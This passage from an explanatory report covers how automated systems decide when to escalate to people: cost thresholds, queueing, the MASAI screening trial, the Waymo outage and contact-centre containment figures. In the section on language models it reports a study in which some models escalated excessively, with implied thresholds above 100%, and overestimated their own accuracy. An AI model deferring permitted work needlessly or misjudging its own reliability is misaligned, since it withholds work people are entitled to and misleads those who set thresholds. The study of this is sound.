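More recent work lets the system choose among several people. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), each expert charges a fee, and the best choice is the one with the lowest expected total cost, counting both the fee and errors. Suppose the retailer also has a specialist who costs $12 a case and makes 1% errors. With $50 at stake, the expected total is $7 for an ordinary reviewer and $12.50 for the specialist. With $500 at stake, it is $25 for the ordinary reviewer and $17 for the specialist. The same calculation can therefore determine both whether to hand a case to a person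 and which person should get it.

### Choosing a threshold from past cases

The retailer can choose a good cut-off even if the bot's confidence scores are inaccurate. It can take 1,000 requests from shadow mode, establish the right decision for each, and sort them by the bot's reported confidence. For every possible cut-off, the retailer counts how many requests the bot would have decided alone and how many of those decisions would have been wrong. Plotting the error rate against the share of requests automated gives a curve. In this invented example, each wrong decision costs $50 and each escalated request $7.

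| Lowest confidence at which the bot acts | Requests it decides | Wrong decisions | Error rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0 | 0 | – | $7,000 |
| 0.98 | 300 | 6 | 2.0% | $5,200 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 22 | 4.4% | $4,600 |
| 0.90 | 700 | 56 | 8.0% | $4,900 |
| 0.86 | 800 | 78 | 9.8% | $5,300 |
| 0.80 | 900 | 106 | 11.8% | $6,000 |
| Full automation | 1,000 | 150 | 15.0% | $7,500 |

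The cheapest cut-off is 0.95. The cost rule would have given 0.86, but this bot is overconfident, and using 0.86 would cost an extra $700. Choosing the cut-off from the data corrects for the overconfidence. This works as long as the bot tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, even if its confidence scores are poor estimates of probability.

A low average error rate can hide losses on the harder requests. Since an escalated request costs $7, automating is worthwhile for any group of requests with an error rate below 14%. Lowering the cut-off from 0.95 to 0.90 gives the bot 200 more requests, of which it gets 34 wrong, or 17%, so automating them costs more than escalating them. The overall error rate at 0.90 is still only 8% because the bot makes fewer mistakes on the easier requests.

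Some organisations can't put a price on an error, so they set a limit instead. If the retailer will accept at most 5% errors among automated decisions, it would again choose a threshold of 0.95. If its staff can review only 300 of every 1,000 requests, it has to use 0.90 and accept the extra errors.

The curve is estimated from a sample, so it may be inaccurate. With 34 errors in 200 requests, the true error rate in that group could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 23%, so automating the group might in fact save a little money. The retailer also picked the best of several cut-offs using one set of requests, which makes the chosen cut-off look slightly better than it is. The retailer should check that cut-off on new requests and redraw the curve when the bot or the mix of requests changes.

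### A threshold tested in a randomised trial

Few randomised trials have tested an escalation threshold. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in Sweden tested one in breast cancer screening. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In MASAI, a threshold on an AI system's score determined whether one radiologist or two read each mammogram.

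*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a screening system in which an AI gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. The system's settings placed about a tenth of examinations at each score. Examinations scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scoring 10 went to two. The system also flagged the riskiest 1% of examinations, and radiologists were told to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

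The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to standard double reading. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the double-reading group. They found more cancers with AI, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0, and the rate of false positives was almost the same.

The number of interval cancers is a better test of whether the single readings were safe than the number of cancers found at screening. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a screening that didn't detect them and before the next one, or within two years of the last. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group screened without AI. The trial's standard for success was to rule out an increase of more than 20%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio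 ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result narrowly met this standard. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

This is good evidence for the procedure as a whole, but it doesn't show the effect of the threshold alone. The radiologists saw the AI's scores and, for examinations scoring 8 or more, could display marks around suspicious areas. This help may have contributed more to the extra cancers found than the choice of who got a second reading. The trial also tested only one threshold, and a threshold of 9 might have worked better. Sánchez (2026) adds in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that none of the trial's three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

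A cut-off based on rank helps a service with limited staff plan its workload. If the top tenth of cases gets a second look, managers know roughly how many to expect. But they can't judge from the cut-off alone whether the case ranked eleventh in every hundred should have been reviewed too. To decide that, they need to weigh the expense of a review against the harm it might prevent.

### How language models decide when to escalate

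Many LLM systems instruct the model to escalate when it is unsure and leave it to determine what counts as unsure. No outside program compares a score with a cut-off, so the model has a threshold that nobody has chosen. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this threshold in eight models, one smaller and one larger from each of four families: Alibaba's Qwen3.5, OpenAI's GPT-5, Meta's Llama and Mistral's models.

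The models had to predict decisions that people had made. The four main datasets recorded whether a guest kept or cancelled a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether people labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. A fifth dataset, about whom a self-driving car should save in a crash, served as a secondary check. The models escalated 68% to 100% of these dilemmas.

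Each test had two turns. In the first, the model received a case, usually with a hint about how predictable it was, such as that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. It made a prediction and gave a one-sentence reason. In the second, it saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers varied the accuracy stated in the hint to see how often each model escalated at each level. They fitted a straight line to the results and took the accuracy at which the model escalated half the time as its implicit threshold.

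The table adds the cost ratio that would justify each threshold under the cost rule.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error, relative to a review, that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 times |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 times |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 times |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 times |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 times |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 times |
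| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

The higher a model's threshold, the more readily it escalates instead of acting. (The paper's introduction reverses this, but its results section is clear.) A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right, which no cost ratio could justify.

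The other thresholds matter to anyone choosing a model, although none is wrong in itself, since the models weren't given the costs in this part of the study. GPT-5-nano's 91% would suit the retailer, whose errors cost ten times as much as a review. GPT-5-mini, from the same family, would usually act on a request it had a 60% chance of getting right, at an expected cost of $20, when a review would cost $5. Size doesn't predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model has a higher threshold than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini has a much lower threshold than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

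DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hints, so the models had to rely on their own estimates of their accuracy. If a model escalated as often as it had with a hint of 85%, the researchers inferred that it estimated its own accuracy at 85%. By this measure, models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). Their average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. The method is indirect, because a model may escalate for reasons other than doubt, and the curves were noisy.

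Averages hid some of the worst errors in models' estimates of their own accuracy. On average, GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80%, close to the actual 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by 38 percentage points for some loan applications and overestimated it by 27 for some Wikipedia comments. Under a single threshold, such a model would send staff many loan applications it could have decided and keep many comments it should have passed on.

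The researchers next tried to get two models to use a chosen threshold. They told each model that a wrong action was four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% the right threshold, and let it reason longer before answering. A decision counted as correct if the model escalated when its accuracy was below 75% or acted when its accuracy was above 75%.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
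| No change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen until it could also reason about them. Reasoning alone made its predictions more accurate but made it escalate less, and the two effects cancelled out. GPT-5-mini improved with either change, perhaps because OpenAI doesn't let users switch off its reasoning entirely. Even with both changes, Qwen made the wrong choice about one time in five. The tests with extra reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, compared with 250 in the others.

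Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on chosen examples, worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that showed how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost of an error, and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The model then chose correctly essentially 100% of the time, with a single error where the two options cost exactly the same. It did as well on film ratings, which it hadn't seen in training.

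Without the hints, though, the fine-tuned model's score fell to about 84%. Fine-tuning had taught it to apply the cost rule but not to estimate its own accuracy, so it did the arithmetic correctly with a made-up accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. Even the 84% score overstates the model's ability. When an error costs 50 times as much as a review, the model should escalate unless it is at least 98% accurate, so almost any guess leads to the right decision. When an error costs four times as much, the guess matters, and the model got only 48% to 68% of decisions right.

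A company can provide that figure itself by checking the model's past decisions on each kind of case. Ordinary software can then compare the figure with the threshold the same way every time, so the model may not need to choose which cases go to a person. The model's own judgement is more useful for cases unlike any in the records, because the company has no figure for them.

These results cover only yes-or-no predictions with fixed costs, and a prediction counted as right if it matched what a person, such as a lender, had decided, even if the decision was poor. OpenAI's two models were small versions from a 2025 model family, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested none of the family's larger models. The models tested are no longer new, and newer ones may estimate their own accuracy better. But thresholds differed so much within families that a company should measure the threshold of the model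 it plans to use, and do so again whenever the vendor updates the model.

### Thresholds that change during a case

The cost rule gives one decision per case, but a system working through a long task gathers more information as it goes. Shaikh calculates when such a system should stop and hand over the task. In his setup, a small language model starts each task and can pass it to a larger, more expensive one. No person is involved, but the calculation takes the same form as the retailer's.

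The estimated chance of success starts at the small model's usual rate, say 60%, or odds of 3 to 2. As the model writes, software records signals of uncertainty, such as how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next words. Past tasks show how common each signal is in successes and in failures. When a signal twice as common in failures as in successes appears, the odds halve to 3 to 4, and the estimate drops to 43%. A second such signal lowers it to 27%.

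Shaikh's simplest rule compares handing over now with finishing the task. The threshold is:

accuracy of the larger model − (cost of handing over ÷ cost of a wrong answer) + (cost of the remaining work ÷ cost of a wrong answer)

The first two terms gave the retailer 0.96 − 0.10 = 0.86. The third term makes handing over a case more attractive early on, when it saves the most work. In Shaikh's simulation of 40-step tasks, the threshold starts at 0.83 and falls to 0.75 by the end.

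This rule performs poorly because it doesn't account for the value of waiting. One more step uses few resources and may show that the small model is doing fine, but the rule hands over 62% of tasks after the first step, when there is hardly any evidence. Shaikh also computes a better schedule by working backwards from the last step. Its threshold stays below 0.10 for almost the whole task and rises to 0.75 for the final decision, so it hands over a task early only when the small model has almost no chance of succeeding. This schedule hands over 40% of tasks instead of 68%, and the share of correct answers rises from 93.4% to 96.0%.

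Better timing doesn't fix a bad estimate. Shaikh added tasks on which the small model was wrong but appeared fully confident. As these rose to 30% of failures, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the system handed over 37% of tasks instead of 47%. Anyone watching only the escalation rate might have thought the system was improving. Shaikh also proves that, for the simple rule, errors in the estimate add at most their average size times the cost of a wrong answer. If a bot's estimates are off by 0.10 on average and a wrong answer costs $50, that is up to $5 a case, as much as the review itself.

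In a test with real models, a small version of Qwen2.5-Coder attempted 257 programming tasks and could hand them to a larger version. Alone, the small model solved 62.3% and the large one 80.9%. Together they solved 74.7% when the small model handed over a task as soon as the estimated chance of success fell below 50%, which happened on average 29% of the way through. To reach about 75%, this approach generated 30% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models produce) than letting the small model finish every task before deciding whether to hand it over. But the token count treats both models' tokens as equal, so it understates the computation the larger model uses. The test also kept the threshold fixed, so it doesn't show whether the computed schedule would work outside a simulation.

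The larger model solved 54 (56%) of the 97 tasks that the small one failed, well below its overall rate of 80.9%. Anyone who used the overall rate to set the threshold would overestimate the benefit of handing tasks over, as the retailer would if it measured its reviewers on easy requests.

If a person takes over, the burden of a handover would also grow during the task. Someone who takes over at step 30 has 30 steps to read and may have to undo some of them. Waiting for more evidence is therefore less worthwhile than in Shaikh's simulation, where the burden of a handover stays the same. The system may also be able to ask a short question instead, which can settle the doubt with less work than a handover.

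## How the number of available staff changes the threshold

The retailer's threshold of 0.86 is based on a review cost of $5, regardless of how many requests are waiting. This is reasonable while some staff are free. Once all staff are busy, each escalated request also delays the ones behind it, so a review costs more than $5. The threshold should then fall, so that the bot decides more of the borderline requests itself instead of sending them to staff who have no time for them.

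### A transfer rule based on waiting time

In *Complementary computing*, Horvitz and Paek (2007) designed a rule for Microsoft's internal phone directory that takes the queue for operators into account. An automated system called VoiceDialer asked callers for a name, tried to match it to one of more than 20,000 entries, and connected the call. In logs of about 60,000 sessions over roughly a year, the system connected the caller in 45% of sessions. The caller pressed a key to get an operator in 25% and hung up in 13%. The system also sent callers to an operator when they reached the limit on errors (12%) or gave a name it judged to be unlisted (6%). In total, about 43% of callers went to an operator after spending time with a system that hadn't connected them.

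The rule is meant to identify these callers early. A session had at most four turns. At each turn, software collected evidence from the dialogue so far, such as the speech recogniser's confidence in its candidate names, whether the same name kept coming up, and the length of the call. A statistical model trained on the logs used this evidence to estimate the probability of each outcome, and other models estimated the session's length under each outcome. For callers who didn't hang up, the outcome model was correct 90% of the time at the first turn, 17 percentage points better than always guessing the most common outcome. At later turns it was correct 75% to 82% of the time.

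The rule then compares two expected times. Let *T* be the time the caller can still expect to spend with the machine, *q* the chance of ending up with an operator anyway, and *W* the current wait for an operator. Staying with the machine takes *T* + *q* × *W* on average, and an immediate transfer takes *W*. The caller should be transferred if staying takes longer, which rearranges to:

transfer if the machine's chance of success < *T*/*W*

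Suppose the machine has a 60% chance of finding the name and needs another 20 seconds. If the wait for an operator is 30 seconds, staying with the machine takes an average of 20 + 0.4 × 30 = 32 seconds, so the rule transfers the caller. If the wait is 90 seconds, staying takes an average of 56 seconds, so the caller stays. The evidence about the call is the same in both cases, but the threshold drops from 0.67 to 0.22.

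Horvitz and Paek tested the rule by replaying logged calls with assumed waits of up to two minutes. With no wait, the rule transferred all the callers who had eventually pressed a key for an operator, and did so before they pressed it. The share transferred early fell along an S-shaped curve as the wait grew. When the analysis included everyone who had ended up with an operator, the share fell more slowly, and the average saving per call was larger but more variable. With waits of 20, 40 and 60 seconds, the rule shortened the average session at every turn of the call.

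These were simulations, so they don't show how real callers would react to an unexpected transfer. They also assumed that operators always give immediate, correct help. The rule counts only time, although the paper sketches a fuller version that adds the operator's pay, the caller's frustration and the cost of losing a caller who hangs up. The rule's most important simplification is to assume that one more transfer doesn't noticeably change the wait, which is reasonable for a large team with time to spare but not for a small team near capacity.

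### What one more escalation costs everyone else

Paek and Horvitz addressed the queue directly in an earlier paper, *Optimizing Automated Call Routing by Integrating Spoken Dialog Models with Queuing Models* (2004). They combined predictions of which calls would fail with a queueing model, which calculates waits from the number of calls and the time each one takes.

The standard formula for a single queue served by several people is Erlang C. Let *N* be the number of staff, *s* the average time a case takes, and *a* the load, which is the number of cases arriving per minute multiplied by *s* in minutes. The load is also the average number of staff who are busy. The probability *P* that a new case has to wait is:

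*P* = *X* / (*X* + *Y*)

*X* = (*a*ᴺ / *N*!) × *N* / (*N* − *a*)

*Y* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ᴺ⁻¹/(*N* − 1)!

Here *N*! means 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to *N*. The mean wait is then:

mean wait = *P* × *s* / (*N* − *a*)

Suppose the retailer has 12 staff and each escalated request takes one of them six minutes. At 100 escalations an hour, the load is 10, *P* is 0.45 and the mean wait is 0.45 × 6 / 2, or about 1.3 minutes. At 115 an hour, the load is 11.5, *P* is 0.84 and the mean wait is 0.84 × 6 / 0.5, or about 10 minutes. A 15% increase in escalations makes the wait more than seven times as long. At 120 an hour, the load equals the number of staff and the queue grows without limit.

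The same formula gives the total waiting time that one more escalation causes, for that customer and everyone behind them in the queue. The last column of the table shows the threshold when the cost of this waiting, assumed to be 10 cents per minute, is added to the $5 cost of a review.

| Escalations an hour | Staff time in use | Mean wait | Total waiting caused by one more escalation | Threshold at this load |
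|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 67% | 13 seconds | 2 minutes | 0.86 |
| 100 | 83% | 1.3 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.83 |
| 110 | 92% | 4.2 minutes | 76 minutes | 0.71 |
| 115 | 96% | 10 minutes | nearly 6 hours | 0.15 |

The retailer needs a threshold that suits the load it produces. For example, 0.71 is right if it results in about 110 escalations an hour. At 0.15, the bot would escalate very little, the queue would empty, and the threshold could rise again, so the retailer wouldn't run the bot at that setting.

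The table also shows a weakness in the 2007 rule, which includes only the caller's own wait. At 115 escalations an hour, the extra customer waits about 10 minutes but causes nearly six hours of waiting, almost all of it for other people. Because the rule leaves out their waits, it transfers too many callers under heavy load. Horvitz and Paek mention that they could add a term to raise the wait with each transfer.

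Erlang C gives long-run averages. At 115 cases an hour, the queue would take many hours to reach its average length, so a busy lunch hour causes less delay than the table suggests. The formula also assumes that nobody gives up waiting and that cases arrive independently, and the second assumption can be badly wrong.

### When one cause produces many escalations

Suppose a courier's tracking system breaks down and 200 extra customers write to the retailer within a few minutes. The bot has the same trouble with all their messages and escalates every one. The 12 staff can handle 120 requests an hour and already receive 100, so they can take only 20 more an hour and need ten hours to clear the backlog. Those 200 cases would hardly change the monthly escalation rate.

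Something similar happened to driverless taxis in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo, which runs the taxis, employs remote staff who answer questions from the cars but don't drive them. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person for confirmation before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests came at once that staff fell behind, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused its service in the area.

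The television reporter Frances Wang (2026) notes in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* that city officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One ambulance was delayed 40 minutes, and cars obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The surge also blocked the phone line that emergency services use to reach Waymo. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called it 31 times and were once on hold for 53 minutes. In a filing to the state's utilities regulator, San Francisco cautions that its records can't fully show the effect on emergency response.

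Waymo hasn't said how many remote staff were working that night. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about one person for every 43 vehicles, though not all the vehicles are on the road at once. Each person covers about 34 rides an hour. The fleet has since grown to more than 3,800, according to Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*.

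The ratio alone doesn't explain the backlog. If a confirmation takes 30 seconds, 70 people can give 8,400 an hour, more than the number of dark signals the cars crossed all day. The requests may have been tightly bunched, each may have taken longer than usual, or only some of the staff may have been able to answer them. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, published alongside Interiano (2026) in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Waymo said that each request goes only to someone certified for that type. It added that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers. This normally keeps the queue short, but it works only when the source of doubt goes away, and a dark signal can stay dark for as long as the power is out. Stalled cars made matters worse because some blocked other robotaxis, as Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of technology and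 law, points out.

Outsiders can't settle the question with Erlang C because they don't know how often the cars request help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Markey asked seven companies for this figure and all seven refused to give it.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's account supports this. The company says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during early deployment and is now adapting them to the size of its fleet. While the fleet was small, an unnecessary question took a few seconds of someone's time, but as Waymo added cars, a single event could set off more questions. Anyone expanding a system in stages should therefore recalculate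 the threshold at each stage, including for a day when many cases go wrong at once.

Waymo's main technical response was a software update that gives cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. In effect, this lowers the threshold during a power cut, which will shorten the queue. But an unusual event may also make the cars' judgement less reliable just when people check it less. The 7,000 crossings are only weak evidence that the change is safe, because Waymo counted the signals that its cars crossed successfully and doesn't say how many of those crossings a person had confirmed.

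### Other ways to shorten the queue or limit its harm

When staff are near capacity, adding one person shortens waits considerably. At 115 escalations an hour, a 13th member of the retailer's staff would cut the mean wait from 10 minutes to 2.3, and a 14th would cut it to less than one. With 14 people, each would be idle about 18% of the time, which is worthwhile because it removes most of the queue. Spare staff help less in a sudden surge. The same 14 people would need five hours to clear the 200 extra requests from the courier's breakdown. If the surge is local, borrowing staff from elsewhere is more practical than keeping enough people idle for the worst day.

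Callbacks don't reduce the work, but they make waiting less unpleasant because customers can do something else until someone rings. Suppose this lowers the cost of waiting from 10 cents a minute to 2. At 110 escalations an hour, the retailer's threshold would then be 0.83 instead of 0.71, so staff could check more requests. But some customers who would have hung up will now stay in the queue. Callbacks also don't help when the system needs help immediately, such as when a car has stopped in a junction.

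When some cases matter much more than others, changing the order in which staff take them can help more than any other change that keeps staffing the same. If 23 of the 115 hourly escalations are urgent and always go first, their mean wait falls from 10 minutes to about 30 seconds, while the mean wait for the other 92 rises to about 12.5 minutes. The overall average doesn't change, since staff do the same amount of work. Waymo told the San Francisco hearing that it had created a triage system of this kind. Triage depends on recognising urgent cases, which can be hard when cases affect each other. Stanford CIS notes that clearing a jam of robotaxis may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the company treats each car separately.

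At 110 escalations an hour, the threshold for a mistake that costs $50 falls from 0.86 to 0.71, but the threshold for a $500 mistake falls only from 0.95 to 0.93. In a surge, the bot should handle more of the decisions where mistakes cost little and keep escalating nearly all of the expensive ones. Lowering every threshold by the same amount would remove human checks where they are most valuable.

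None of these measures guarantees that someone will answer in time, so the system also needs a safe default while it waits. For a refund request, the bot can leave the money where it is and tell the customer when to expect a reply. Interiano, of the self-driving truck company Aurora, says that if nobody responds to a truck's request, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. This keeps it out of the way of traffic, which stopping in the lane would not. But a default that is safe for one vehicle may not be safe for many. A few dozen taxis waiting at a junction can block a street to fire engines, and they may not all find somewhere to pull over. Designers should test what would happen if every unit in the area used the default at once.

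The last option is to give the automated system less work. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more staff or moves sessions to another centre. Offering fewer robotaxis reduces the number of rides that could need help, and doing so before a queue forms is less disruptive than suspending the service afterwards, as Waymo had to do.

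For the retailer, however, slowing the bot would lengthen the staff's queue. Customers would still want their refunds, and the enquiries the bot didn't accept would go straight to the same 12 people unless the retailer persuaded some customers to come back later. An AI agent working through internal tasks is more like the robotaxi, because a task it hasn't started generates no approval prompts and can usually wait until tomorrow.

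## Fallback rates in contact centres and similar services

Companies report that their automated systems finish anywhere from about a third to more than nine-tenths of cases without human help. Much of this variation comes from differences in how companies count.

### Several rates from one day

Suppose the online shop's bot has reached a later stage and now receives 740 of the day's 1,000 enquiries, while the other 260 go straight to staff. Of the 740, 280 go on to a member of staff and 460 end without one. Within a week, 90 of those 460 customers write again about the same problem.

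| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Containment rate | 460 / 740 | 62% |
| Share of all enquiries that the bot closed | 460 / 1,000 | 46% |
| Share of all enquiries that the bot closed with no repeat contact | 370 / 1,000 | 37% |
| Escalation rate | 280 / 740 | 38% |
| Share of all enquiries that reached staff | 540 / 1,000 | 54% |

All five figures are correct. The bot's vendor would probably advertise the 62%, but the manager planning shifts needs the 54%. The 37% is closest to the share of customers the bot helped, although some of those 370 may have given up without getting an answer.

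The shop can raise its containment rate without improving the bot. If it sends 240 of the hardest enquiries straight to staff, and the bot closes 400 of the remaining 500, containment rises to 80%. But the bot now closes 40% of all enquiries instead of 46%, and staff receive 600 cases instead of 540. In a staged deployment, containment tends to fall as the shop gives the bot harder enquiries, even while the bot closes a larger share of all enquiries.

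The containment rate also depends on whether the service counts chats or customers. Suppose a customer gives up on the bot in the morning, gives up again in the evening, and reaches a member of staff the next day. The bot contained two of the three chats, but it did not contain the customer. A bot that frustrates people into trying again can therefore have a higher containment rate per chat.

### Published figures from six services

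Official bodies published the figures for two of the services below. *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2025) audits an American government phone line, and *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (SEC, 2025) is an order by the US securities regulator against a seller of drive-through ordering systems. Microsoft's figures come from a randomised trial in *AI Revolution on Chat Bot* (Peng, Swiatek and colleagues, 2023). OpenAI published the figures for Klarna, a Swedish payments company that uses its models. The most recent figure, for Commonwealth Bank in Australia, appears in Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts*. The Utah figure is from the prescription pilot described earlier.

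| Service and period | Figure | Share of what | What counts | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Social Security phone line, October 2024 to September 2025 | 37% automated | 93.5 million calls | Automation served the caller and no employee took the call | The agency, checked by the SSA Office of the Inspector General |
| Microsoft's GPT-based support bot, May to October 2023 | 7.9% escalated | 835 sessions in which the user engaged with the bot | The user asked for an engineer | Peng and colleagues |
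| Microsoft's scripted support bot, same period | 17.1% escalated | 578 such sessions | The user asked for an engineer | Peng and colleagues |
| Prescription renewals in Utah, first five months of the 2026 pilot | 28% escalated | Renewal cases | The AI passed the case to a physician | The pilot, as TechTarget reported it |
| Presto's newer drive-through system, June to December 2023 | About 30% automated | Orders at pilot restaurants | No person entered the order | SEC |
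| Klarna's assistant, first month, early 2024 | Two-thirds of chats | Customer service chats | The assistant held the conversation | Klarna, published by OpenAI |
| Commonwealth Bank's chatbot, May 2026 | Almost 90% "resolved" | Chatbot conversations | No employee helped | Information Age names no source |

The figures are not comparable enough to rank these services. Microsoft's trial leaves out the 57% of sessions in which the user never engaged with the bot, while the phone line's denominator includes callers who got a busy message. This makes it misleading to compare Microsoft's 92% (100% minus its 7.9%) with the phone line's 37%. Klarna's two-thirds is more like the 740 enquiries that the shop's bot joined than the 460 it closed. The tasks also differ. Microsoft's phone directory, which connected 45% of callers without an operator in the 2007 study, was far more primitive than the other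 systems in the table, but it would rank in the middle because it only had to recognise a name.

### A government phone line

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays pensions and disability benefits. People who call its national number can use an automated service or ask for an employee. The automated service can verify benefits, order replacement Medicare cards and check the status of a claim, and a chatbot answers 74 common questions.

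In the year to September 2025, automation served 34.7 million calls and employees served 33.1 million. The other 25.7 million calls, more than a quarter, ended without service. In most of these, the caller hung up while waiting or missed a callback. Some callers accepted a callback that the agency never made, because it cancels any left over at the end of the day. About 3 million heard a message telling them to call later because the queues were full.

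The rates for these calls also vary widely depending on what is counted. Automation handled 37% of all calls, but 51% of the calls that received service. If the agency recorded only whether an employee joined, it could report the 65% of calls that ended without one as its containment rate, although more than four in ten of those calls provided no service to the caller.

The audit contains no resolution rate for the automated calls. In the agency's post-call survey, 87% of respondents said the agency had resolved their issue on the first contact, but only people who speak to an employee can take this survey, so the figure does not apply to the 34.7 million callers who never spoke to anyone. The agency collects comments on automation through its website, along with comments on all its other services.

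The agency also overcounted automated calls until April 2025 because it counted each automated response as a call. A caller who asked about a replacement card and then about the nearest office counted twice. The SSA Office of the Inspector General judged the agency's published figures accurate overall, and these counts accurate from May onwards, but didn't explain whether the yearly total corrects the earlier months. If the total doesn't correct them, the true share is below 37%. The same error may account for some of the reported growth in automated calls, from about 300,000 a month in the previous year to almost 2.9 million, though the agency also installed a new phone system with more automated options.

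Waiting times affect how many calls end without an employee, even if the automated service stays the same. In January 2025, callers who stayed on hold waited an average of an hour and 40 minutes, and 3.4 million calls ended in the queue, or 48 for every 100 that the agency served. Between January and September, the agency moved about 1,000 employees a day from its local offices to the phones. By September, the average wait on hold was 19 minutes and 911,000 calls ended in the queue, or 18 for every 100 served. A containment rate that included abandoned calls would have counted January's 3.4 million as successes for automation, when callers were having the most trouble getting through.

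The agency's headline measure of waiting, "average speed of answer", makes this hard to see. It was 7 minutes in September 2025, but it counts anyone who accepts the first offer of a callback as waiting zero minutes, and callbacks took about an hour that month. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) gives an average of 59 minutes for callers who turned down the callback and stayed on the line, about 43 minutes longer than the headline measure. The agency no longer publishes the longer figure. Its commissioner, Frank Bisignano, told lawmakers that it had changed its measures to avoid discouraging people from calling. Neither figure includes callers who hung up or lost their place, who waited an average of 22 minutes in September.

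### A randomised comparison of two bots

Comparing systems within one service avoids many of these problems, provided that users are randomly assigned to them. Peng and colleagues ran such a trial on a bot that helps Microsoft's own software developers with login and access problems. The older version led users through a flowchart of fixed options to a document that might answer their question. The new version let them ask in their own words and wrote a reply from the same set of documents. It used GPT-4 at first, but in the second half of the trial some users got the cheaper GPT-3.5. Users unhappy with the reply could escalate to an engineer.

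Users engaged with a bot in 1,413 of 3,296 sessions, 578 with the scripted bot and 835 with the GPT-based bot. They escalated 99 of the scripted bot's engaged sessions (17.1%) and 66 of the GPT-based bot's (7.9%). The difference is 9.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5.6 to 12.8, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The researchers randomised sessions rather than people, so a developer who got no help from one bot could return with the same question and be assigned the other, which might distort the comparison. In the last month of the trial they recorded each user's identity, so they could compare first sessions alone. The gap in escalation rates was wider in those sessions, at 6.3% for the GPT-based bot and 20.4% for the scripted one, but these figures are based on only 31 escalations.

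A more serious limitation is that the trial measured whether users escalated, not whether they got a correct answer. A developer who gave up counts the same as one who got access. Peng and colleagues treat a low escalation rate as a sign of a good bot. That is a fair assumption for developers, who can't work until they log in and so have a strong reason to call an engineer. It would be a much weaker assumption for the shop, whose customers can buy from someone else.

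The definition of an engaged session also differed between the arms. A session with the GPT-based bot counted if the user posted a question and received a reply, while a session with the scripted bot counted if the user used any one function. The looser definition could include more idle visitors, who rarely escalate, and so make the scripted bot look better than it was. The two versions had similar engagement rates, so the difference in definitions probably had little effect.

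The new bot saved Microsoft's engineers only about 13 hours over five months. At the scripted bot's rate, the 835 sessions would have led to about 143 escalations instead of 66, and engineers allow ten minutes for each. A company with thousands of escalations a day would save far more time from the same reduction, if it could achieve it.

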